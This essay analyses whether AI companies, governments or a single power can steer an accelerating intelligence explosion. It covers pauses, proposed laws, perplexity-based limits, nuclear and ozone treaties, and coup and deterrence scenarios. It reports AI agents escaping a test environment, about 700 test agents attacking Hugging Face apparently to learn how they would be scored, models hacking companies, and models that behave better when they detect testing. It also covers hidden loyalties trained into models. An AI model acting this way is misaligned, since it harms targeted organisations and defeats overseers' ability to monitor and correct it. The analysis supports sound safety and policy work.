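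The best test so far is a promise about outside inspection. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly an employee's access who check whether a company keeps its safety promises. Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI, and *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's proposal. By December both Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to admit evaluators, but Mowshowitz says the companies have stopped short of giving them an employee's access, partly to protect trade secrets. The promise spread in days, while the access has spread more slowly. Concern for reputation probably favors visible commitments in general, since a recruit can see that a company has evaluators but not which files they can open.

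Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. He also says the strategy works to some extent for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz takes this last point as a reason not to race for the lead, particularly because he thinks even the best current practice is badly inadequate.

Developers can steer the acceleration only if they can hold back, are willing to do so even when it hurts them, have a large enough lead to do so without being overtaken, and understand their models well enough to know when it is necessary. The events of 2026 provide some evidence on each condition.

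### Whether developers hold back

Developers can hold back, and in 2026 they did so several times. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is sceptical of the company, quotes Amodei's estimate that this probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company took a two-week pause from some of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its models for release, and it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until the 28th. In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that this came "at a real competitive cost". Later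 that month OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

These pauses were short. By early December, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz describes in *AI #197* as the latest frontier model.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Anthropic wanted the time to improve alignment and to protect the model against theft. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and barred each new frontier model from research on more capable AI for its first 14 days. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic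 delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety-related projects, which may be the biggest sacrifice because skilled researchers are scarce.

Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on such a blatant deception. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus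 it filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors may have been rewarding caution, as the race to the top predicts. But they could have read about the delay a month earlier, and a major stock index was adding the shares that day, so funds that track the index had to buy them.

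Anthropic has become less willing to bind itself in advance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will require as its models improve, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the same behaviour, because its leading team takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. The later delays show that Anthropic will still slow down by choice, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the November measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The company could therefore drop them when a rival catches up, which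 is when they would matter most.

### Whether they are far enough ahead

Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He therefore calls a six-week delay "very substantial". Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. A delay also means more lost progress as the field speeds up. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, a six-week delay now loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay used to.

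Google did not slow down in the same period. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says the last of them ranks first on an outside index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. At about that time, Alberto thought that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. If Google's claim about the ranking is accurate, that judgment was outdated about two months later.

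The leads are also short compared with the time developers say they need. In September Amodei suggested that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. No developer has a lead that long over its American rivals, and the lead over Chinese ones would at best cover the lower end of that range. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, speaks for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary, which would make an international agreement almost unavoidable.

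A developer can also try to lengthen its lead. If a rival steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, the rival gets the model without training it. Anthropic's delay therefore helps protect its lead, though it also uses that lead up. Amodei's other way to lengthen the lead is tighter export controls on advanced chips, which only governments can impose.

### What developers know about their models

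Developers can't steer a system if they don't notice when it does something they never intended. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to and it had nothing to do with their task. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. OpenAI had the best view of the agents, but according to its own technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and OpenAI didn't trace it to them until 20 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in four days earlier.

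Other developers have had similar trouble. According to KTVU, Meta's Muse hacked another company. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed in September, only after the *Wall Street Journal* inquired, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

Amodei treats such failures as reasons to slow down and fix things. According to NDTV Profit, he wants to use the extra time for better operations (such as monitoring and isolating test systems), alignment research, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and better testing. Mowshowitz calls the underlying belief the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it.

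The incidents give this theory partial support. Meta blamed a misconfigured test, which a more careful team could have set up properly. Diario TI reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, so looking for faults does turn them up, though the number also suggests how many the company had been missing. But a secure test environment only prevents agents from acting on their aims. It wouldn't explain why 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered, or stop agents from doing the same once a company deployed them with internet access.

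Developers may also come to know less about their models as the models improve. OpenAI has said its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the main methods of checking alignment to get worse, and models to detect more often that they are being tested or trained. A model that detects a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. This weakens Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out, and it would need the kind of evidence that Pachocki expects to get worse.

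### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei used to think that slowing down AI development made little sense. He writes that when people proposed it in 2023, nobody could have used the time well, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI was speeding up AI research and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar aims and greater abilities could take over the entire internet.

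He had already asked for mandatory testing in June, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. In September he proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. His November essay sets out five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier developers. Diario TI describes them in detail:

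1. Developers would assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.
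4. Developers would wait before using a much more capable model to improve later frontier models. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. Safety research would be exempt.
5. Regulators would block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but doesn't propose any levels.

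The rules on training and internal use would apply to a company that automates its own research before it sells anything. Mowshowitz supports most of the list but doubts that the assessments and tests would constrain companies. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework written to satisfy California's law and a separate policy that it actually follows, and he thinks less scrupulous companies could easily write reports that look good.

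Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor, according to Freedom Bunker. The comparison is slightly inaccurate because a control rod can stop a reaction by lowering k, while a waiting period only slows the process, as delayed neutrons do, unless the agency keeps extending it.

The effect of a wait depends on how long a generation of AI otherwise takes. If developers release a better model every three months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 16%, and a 90-day wait doubles it. As generations get shorter, the wait becomes a larger share of each one, and no cycle can be shorter than the wait. The table shows the resulting maximum number of generations per year and the total time spent waiting over six generations.

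| Wait for each new model | Most generations in a year | Total wait over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 84 days |
| 60 days | 6 | 360 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 540 days |

The 84 days come from Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumed that Anthropic would be unable to stop its own AI after six more generations, though he thought it might take fewer. On the same assumption, the waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose would gain a year to a year and a half, close to the time he hoped for in September.

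All these figures overstate the delay somewhat, because a company's older models can keep doing research during the wait. The rule also covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could avoid it by making many small improvements, unless regulators compared each model with the last one that had gone through a full wait. The exemption for safety research is another weak point. Tech Trenches notes that under Anthropic's 14-day rule, Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what as capabilities work.

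Amodei's figures also explain why he asks for a law instead of adopting the longer wait himself. A company with a three-month lead that waited 90 days on its own could lose its whole lead in one generation.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a rival proposal on the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could relax the limits as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but they would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

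Altman and Brockman think humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI, so they would limit it even if it did nothing wrong. Amodei's principles set no such limit and would allow a model of any capability if its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's proposal in effect answers the handover debate. Altman calls it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, and Constantin lists some that are missing: where the first limit would be, who would check, and what would happen to a developer that exceeded the limit.

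Pachocki had suggested a way to measure progress towards such limits in his essay of 22 November. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so better predictions give a lower score. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or 0.69. Its perplexity would be 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely options. The table shows the scores that Pachocki gives for OpenAI's models, with perplexities calculated assuming he uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

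| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before crossing it. For example, they might have to develop a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He considers this urgent because he thinks AI could start producing many pretraining advances in quick succession as soon as 2027, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up.

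Perplexity would be useful for setting limits on AI development because it doesn't depend on how much of the research AI has done, and it reflects gains from more efficient algorithms, which a cap on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls it a natural metric to build limits around. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores.

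Pachocki himself names four weaknesses. Developers use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. His own figures are for OpenAI's internal code, which its rivals presumably can't use. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it leaves out progress made after pretraining. This last weakness is serious because, as Mowshowitz points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite coming out almost three years apart. OpenAI made nearly all its progress in that period by teaching models to reason, and a limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress.

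The remaining weakness is that nobody knows the lowest achievable score. Text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal model would score above zero. An improvement from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of a model's avoidable error if the lowest achievable score is 0.6, but only 15% if it is 0.3. Pachocki expects small gains to mean larger increases in intelligence as models approach that minimum, which makes it hard to choose a safe limit in advance.

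It is also hard to predict which abilities a model will have at a given perplexity score. Pachocki says it wasn't clear beforehand that models would gain their present abilities at these scores, and Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Perplexity can signal that something new is coming, but not whether it will be dangerous. It also can't measure how far AI is ahead of people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were already worse than fairly small language models at predicting the next token.

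### Whether a developer should stop alone

Both companies say they can't steer the process by themselves. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Amodei writes that nobody should rely solely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, since even one that ignored the rules could endanger the public. Their critics disagree about what a developer should do in the meantime.

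Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop. He finds its 14 days almost absurdly inadequate and objects that Amodei makes the longer wait conditional on his competitors. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever the others do. Supporters call this policy SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness".

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic with a rough calculation. Suppose the company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If it stops, the chance is 60%, but if it continues and has an even chance of getting there first, the overall chance is 70%, so stopping looks like the worse choice.

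The calculation assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the race more dangerous. If competition from Anthropic made every developer hurry, cutting each one's chance of success by 10 percentage points, the overall chance would be 60% whether or not Anthropic stopped. If the cut were larger, Anthropic should stop. Amodei concedes that leading accelerates the field but doesn't say by how much. The calculation also leaves out the hope of SURA's supporters that a dramatic halt by a leading company would persuade governments or rivals to act. Its two starting figures are guesses, and each company is likely to rate itself above its competitors.

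Others want the whole industry to pause. Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Amodei answers that a pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. Only the first reason depends on rivals. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

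Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, attacks the proposals from the opposite side. He thinks rules that only companies with large legal teams can satisfy would let the present leaders write the rules and shut others out. Amodei's exemption for smaller companies partly addresses this, and blocking the most capable models would hold back the leaders first. But start-ups would still have to meet the full requirements as they neared the frontier, where they might begin to threaten the incumbents. Le Pogam also objects that the plan would give officials the power to shut AI down but includes no explanation of how to make sure they use it well.

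## Whether governments or a single power can steer it

Le Pogam's worry about officials applies to any plan that relies on the state, but governments have powers that no developer has. A government can impose the same rules on every company in its territory, so a careful developer doesn't fall behind local rivals by complying. In the race game, it can impose the fine that makes holding back the best choice. It can also negotiate with other governments about companies it doesn't regulate.

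Officials could steer a runaway acceleration only if they knew what companies were doing, could limit or halt it, and could check that rival countries kept to similar limits. They would also have to decide most of this in advance. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

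### What governments would have to put in place

Chan and colleagues propose three priorities for governments: finding out how far companies have automated AI research, developing ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society for its effects.

Companies use new models internally before they sell them, so automation could advance far before outsiders noticed. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers report standard figures to governments and outside auditors. The spending figures that Cunningham and colleagues also want would help to predict an explosion. Other figures, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems make, could show that one had begun. Like Amodei, Chan and colleagues also suggest outside tests before internal use, and inspectors inside companies like those already in American nuclear power stations. These inspectors would have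 many incidents to examine. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, mostly without known harm.

A government could constrain an explosion by requiring adequate safeguards before a developer expands its automated research, or by limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period. It could also arrange with data-centre operators to pause particular research jobs, which would be less disruptive than cutting power to a whole building. Chan and colleagues also want governments to develop tools for verifying international agreements, and to make clear whether and how they would deter another country from scaling up automated research.

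Preparing society includes writing emergency plans and helping officials use AI to work faster. It also includes giving legislatures, courts and citizens' groups capable AI of their own, so that they can detect and contest abuses by the executive. Such safeguards can take years to build.

Chan and colleagues don't propose values for the hardest settings, which are the level of automation that should trigger a limit and the maximum pace. That is understandable, because nobody knows the value of r. But a government that hadn't chosen a trigger would have to argue about one during the acceleration, when delay would do the most harm. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

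### Where the rules stand

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking, and promised internal checks that the monitoring works, outside audits and board oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor in place by the end of the year, and to set minimum internal standards and hold a first board review by the end of January.

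The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but no penalty, and it gives officials no power to halt the company's work. The companies also choose and pay their own auditors. The accord might still help in an assurance game, where a developer needs some reason to believe its rivals are being careful.

Binding rules may follow. Trump has set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which is due to report around the start of February. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Clayton says developers are responsible for what their AI agents do, and the task force is considering whether to make them report incidents. One case that prompted this occurred during tests, when Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department.

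The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. It covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original bill would have barred states from adding duties in these areas, but its Democratic sponsor now wants stricter state laws to survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

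Several states have pursued their own AI laws. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. A Utah bill failed this year after the White House called it "unfixable", but its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports Fiefia's objection to a proposal to suspend state rules for three years, a period he calls "a lifetime in AI".

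The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The strictest rules generally apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can demand information, test a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, a Californian company that withdrew its model from Europe could still use it for research in California.

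None of this gives a government a reliable view of automated research. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules in California, New York and the EU either don't cover automated research adequately or don't specify which figures companies must report. Thresholds based on computing power also weaken with time. If algorithms become three to ten times as efficient each year, in two years a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today with between a ninth and a hundredth of the computing power. The leading developers would probably still exceed the threshold because they keep building larger models, but developers behind them could reach today's frontier without crossing it.

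The United States and China have even less to enforce between them. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents, which could matter in a crisis. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if one country's AI agents got into the other's sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how the first country's government would prove that it hadn't ordered an attack. An investor quoted in the same article asks whether the agreement defines an incident and who would staff the channel on each side.

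The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing. Days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its controls on advanced chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. The agreement on military operations wouldn't apply to a company that lets AI design its next model.

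### What earlier agreements could check

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. The idea came from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which had concluded that inspection alone would fail because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. If the authority alone could run such plants, any plant in national hands would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to work out what it was for.

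The Baruch Plan failed because neither side would go first. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls worked, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed before it accepted any controls. Soviet diplomats also refused to give up their veto over punishments for violations, and expected American allies to dominate the proposed international authority. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in 1949.

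The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, was less ambitious. It let five states keep their weapons for the time being, while the other members promised not to acquire any and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. Inspection is possible because a bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which countries can make only in specialised plants. John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine do. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, since American protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own. It has also failed several times. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in 1991, and North Korea left the treaty before testing a bomb in 2006.

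The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Inspection would have been difficult, because the same fermenters can grow germs for vaccines or for weapons, and a laboratory can destroy its stocks before an inspector arrives. Negotiators spent years on a system of checks, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that the checks would catch violators.

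The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, was easier to enforce. A few companies made most of these chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, came to support limits as it developed substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Scientists could also check the results by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and a later study traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

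AI shares some features with each case. Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium because few companies can make them, and only one, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. A frontier training run uses a data centre large enough to detect by satellite or by its electricity use. Cooperating governments could count chips as they leave the factory and inspect the sites that receive them.

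A trained model is a file, which a thief can copy more easily than a germ culture, and a researcher may be able to memorise a better algorithm. Instruments can't detect AI research in the atmosphere as they can fallout from a nuclear test. The biggest difficulty is that the same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and run automated research in the afternoon. An inspector who saw only a busy data centre couldn't tell which it was doing, just as one who saw only a fermenter couldn't tell whether it was used for vaccines or weapons. The inspector would need records of what the chips were doing, which companies guard as trade secrets and governments may regard as military secrets.

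The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed controlling entire nuclear facilities, because it is easier to check who owns a facility than how it is used. For AI, governments could jointly run the largest data centres, or limit how many advanced chips anyone else may have. Cheating would then be much easier to detect, at least until more efficient algorithms made small numbers of chips dangerous too. But the governments in charge would control most of the world's computing power, and they would need a level of trust in each other that the United States and the Soviet Union lacked in 1946.

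The incentives also differ. DuPont could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals, and most countries could live without nuclear weapons if their neighbours did. A country that gave up automated research would have no substitute and might fear permanent defeat. But a government that expected to lose control of its own AI would want limits even if it trusted nobody. Agreement therefore depends partly on whether governments come to believe the extinction camp, and good evidence of danger could persuade them faster than any treaty conference.

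### Control by a single power

A single world power would remove the problem of verification between rivals. In "What Is a Singleton?" (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control the major features of its territory, including taxation. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It needn't manage everyday life, and even a strong set of effectively enforced global norms would qualify.

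Bostrom thought a singleton could solve coordination problems that competing states cannot. It would have no arms race to win, so it could leave a dangerous technology alone. It could stop companies or countries from using up shared resources. It could also prevent a slower loss, in which competition favours whoever gives up leisure, art or anything else that doesn't help them compete, until little that people valued remains. Barnett and colleagues' argument that no one can opt out would fail for a singleton, because nobody could punish it for opting out.

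Bostrom also recognised that if a singleton went wrong, the whole civilisation would go wrong with it. There would be no neighbouring state to offer refuge, set a better example or defeat it in war. Someone would also have to create the singleton first, and if rivals can't agree to set one up, as von Neumann expected, one side would have to win.

Advanced AI could make it easier to seize power. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone seizing power has so far needed the cooperation of many others. When hardliners tried to take over in Moscow in August 1991, soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems that could replace soldiers and officials would remove this check.

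Davidson and his co-authors describe three routes to such a coup. A head of state could insist that military and government AI be loyal to him instead of to the law. Someone at an AI company could train hidden loyalties into a model. The model might pass those loyalties on to models it helped build, and many institutions might use it without knowing about them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons or hack opponents. An intelligence explosion makes this last route more dangerous, because a lead of a few months could become enormous before anyone else had comparable systems.

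They recommend that developers and governments agree on rules for legitimate use, search models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent institutions access to the most capable systems. These measures are much easier to adopt before anyone knows who will be in the lead, but they are hard to enforce against the person at the top. A president who controls the army's AI may control the inspectors too, and no one has a reliable test for a loyalty that a capable model conceals.

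A successful coup might also last. Dictatorships usually face a crisis when the dictator dies, because successors want different things and officials change sides. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" (2022) that AI could remove these causes of change. A regime could record its values in detail, train AI systems to apply them, and have those systems do the work of government and defence. The systems wouldn't age, and the regime could compare copies to correct any drift. For example, suppose each of three copies has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting a particular item wrong before the next check. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two copies are wrong is about 3 in a million. With enough copies and regular checks, the original values could survive for millions of years.

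The argument holds only if a regime has solved alignment, no outside power can overthrow it, and people can specify values well enough for machines to apply them in circumstances nobody foresaw. Copying the record of those values protects it, but every copy could share the same mistake from the start, and copying doesn't settle what the record means in a new case. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest keeping the original AI systems available to consult on such questions. Lock-in is not always bad, since the same methods could preserve a liberal constitution, but they would also preserve the founders' errors.

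In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would try to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, because the rival could either succeed and dictate terms to everyone or lose control of its AI, in which case everyone might die. Sabotage could begin with spying and secret interference in training runs and escalate to open cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and hope it would deter anyone from seeking dominance.

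Suppose a rival's project has probability q of going ahead and ending in domination or disaster, which would inflict a loss L on a state. A strike would prevent this with probability w and would do the state harm C, including harm from retaliation. Striking looks worthwhile when q·w·L is greater than C. If L is 100, C is 20 and a strike is certain to work, the state attacks once q exceeds 20%. If a strike has only an even chance of working, the threshold rises to 40%. Inspections or a credible promise to share power would lower q and make it safer not to strike. Discovering that the rival has a secret project would raise q.

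This standoff would be less stable than nuclear deterrence. A country can wait for a nuclear attack and still retaliate, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival crosses a threshold that nobody can see clearly. Leaders might strike over a false alarm or wait too long. A state that expected an attack would also scatter its data centres or put them underground, which would make inspection harder. The threat of sabotage might still hold back the most reckless projects and push governments towards negotiations, but it could also start a war.

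### Dividing the power to steer

MacAskill and Moorhouse want to prevent one group from gaining all this power by spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. But in most cases in Armstrong and colleagues' model, more competitors mean fewer precautions, so a policy that prevents a takeover could intensify the race. Concentrating AI in one well-guarded project would ease the race but increase the danger of a takeover.

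Governments can reduce this conflict by dividing the power to stop AI work more carefully than the power to build AI. Suppose that a regulator, a court and a legislative committee can each vote to halt a developer's work, and that each has an 80% chance of recognising a real emergency and a 10% chance of voting for a halt that only serves a private interest. If they judge independently, the number of votes required greatly affects how likely they are to halt work in a real emergency and how likely they are to halt it for a private interest.

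| Votes needed for a halt | Real emergencies halted | Abusive halts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99% | 27% |
| Two of three | 90% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

A single official with the same judgment would stop 80% of emergencies and allow 10% of abuses, so requiring two votes out of three does better on both counts. Sharing power need not weaken steering, as long as the bodies can vote quickly. They could shorten the delay by agreeing on triggers in advance, or by letting any one body order a pause of a few days that lapses unless a second agrees.

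The sums hold only if the bodies are independent. If all three rely on the same AI system for evidence and advice, and that system has a hidden loyalty, it could mislead them all at once. They would need systems from different developers and some people who could check the evidence themselves.

No court or committee can order the American or Chinese government to halt AI development. The Montreal Protocol worked without such an authority because its members could detect cheating and restrict trade with outsiders. A similar agreement on AI could limit chips, let inspectors into large data centres and cut off supplies to countries that refused to join. It would let governments slow the acceleration and rule out some of its worst uses, but none of them would control where it ends. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 13 years after chemists warned about the ozone layer. An intelligence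 explosion would leave far less time, so governments would have to build most of the system for enforcing an AI agreement before the explosion began.

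## What a utopian outcome is and how hard it is to reach

Premise 4 is only that an undirected process has no particular reason to end in what people value. If nobody chooses where the acceleration ends, the chance of a good ending still depends partly on how many of the possible endings are good, just as someone throwing darts blindfolded will hit a barn door far more often than a coin stuck to it.

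### Four standards

People who argue about utopia use at least four standards of success.

| Standard | What it takes | A future that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Better than today | Life goes better overall than it does now | A permanent world dictatorship, even one with excellent medicine |
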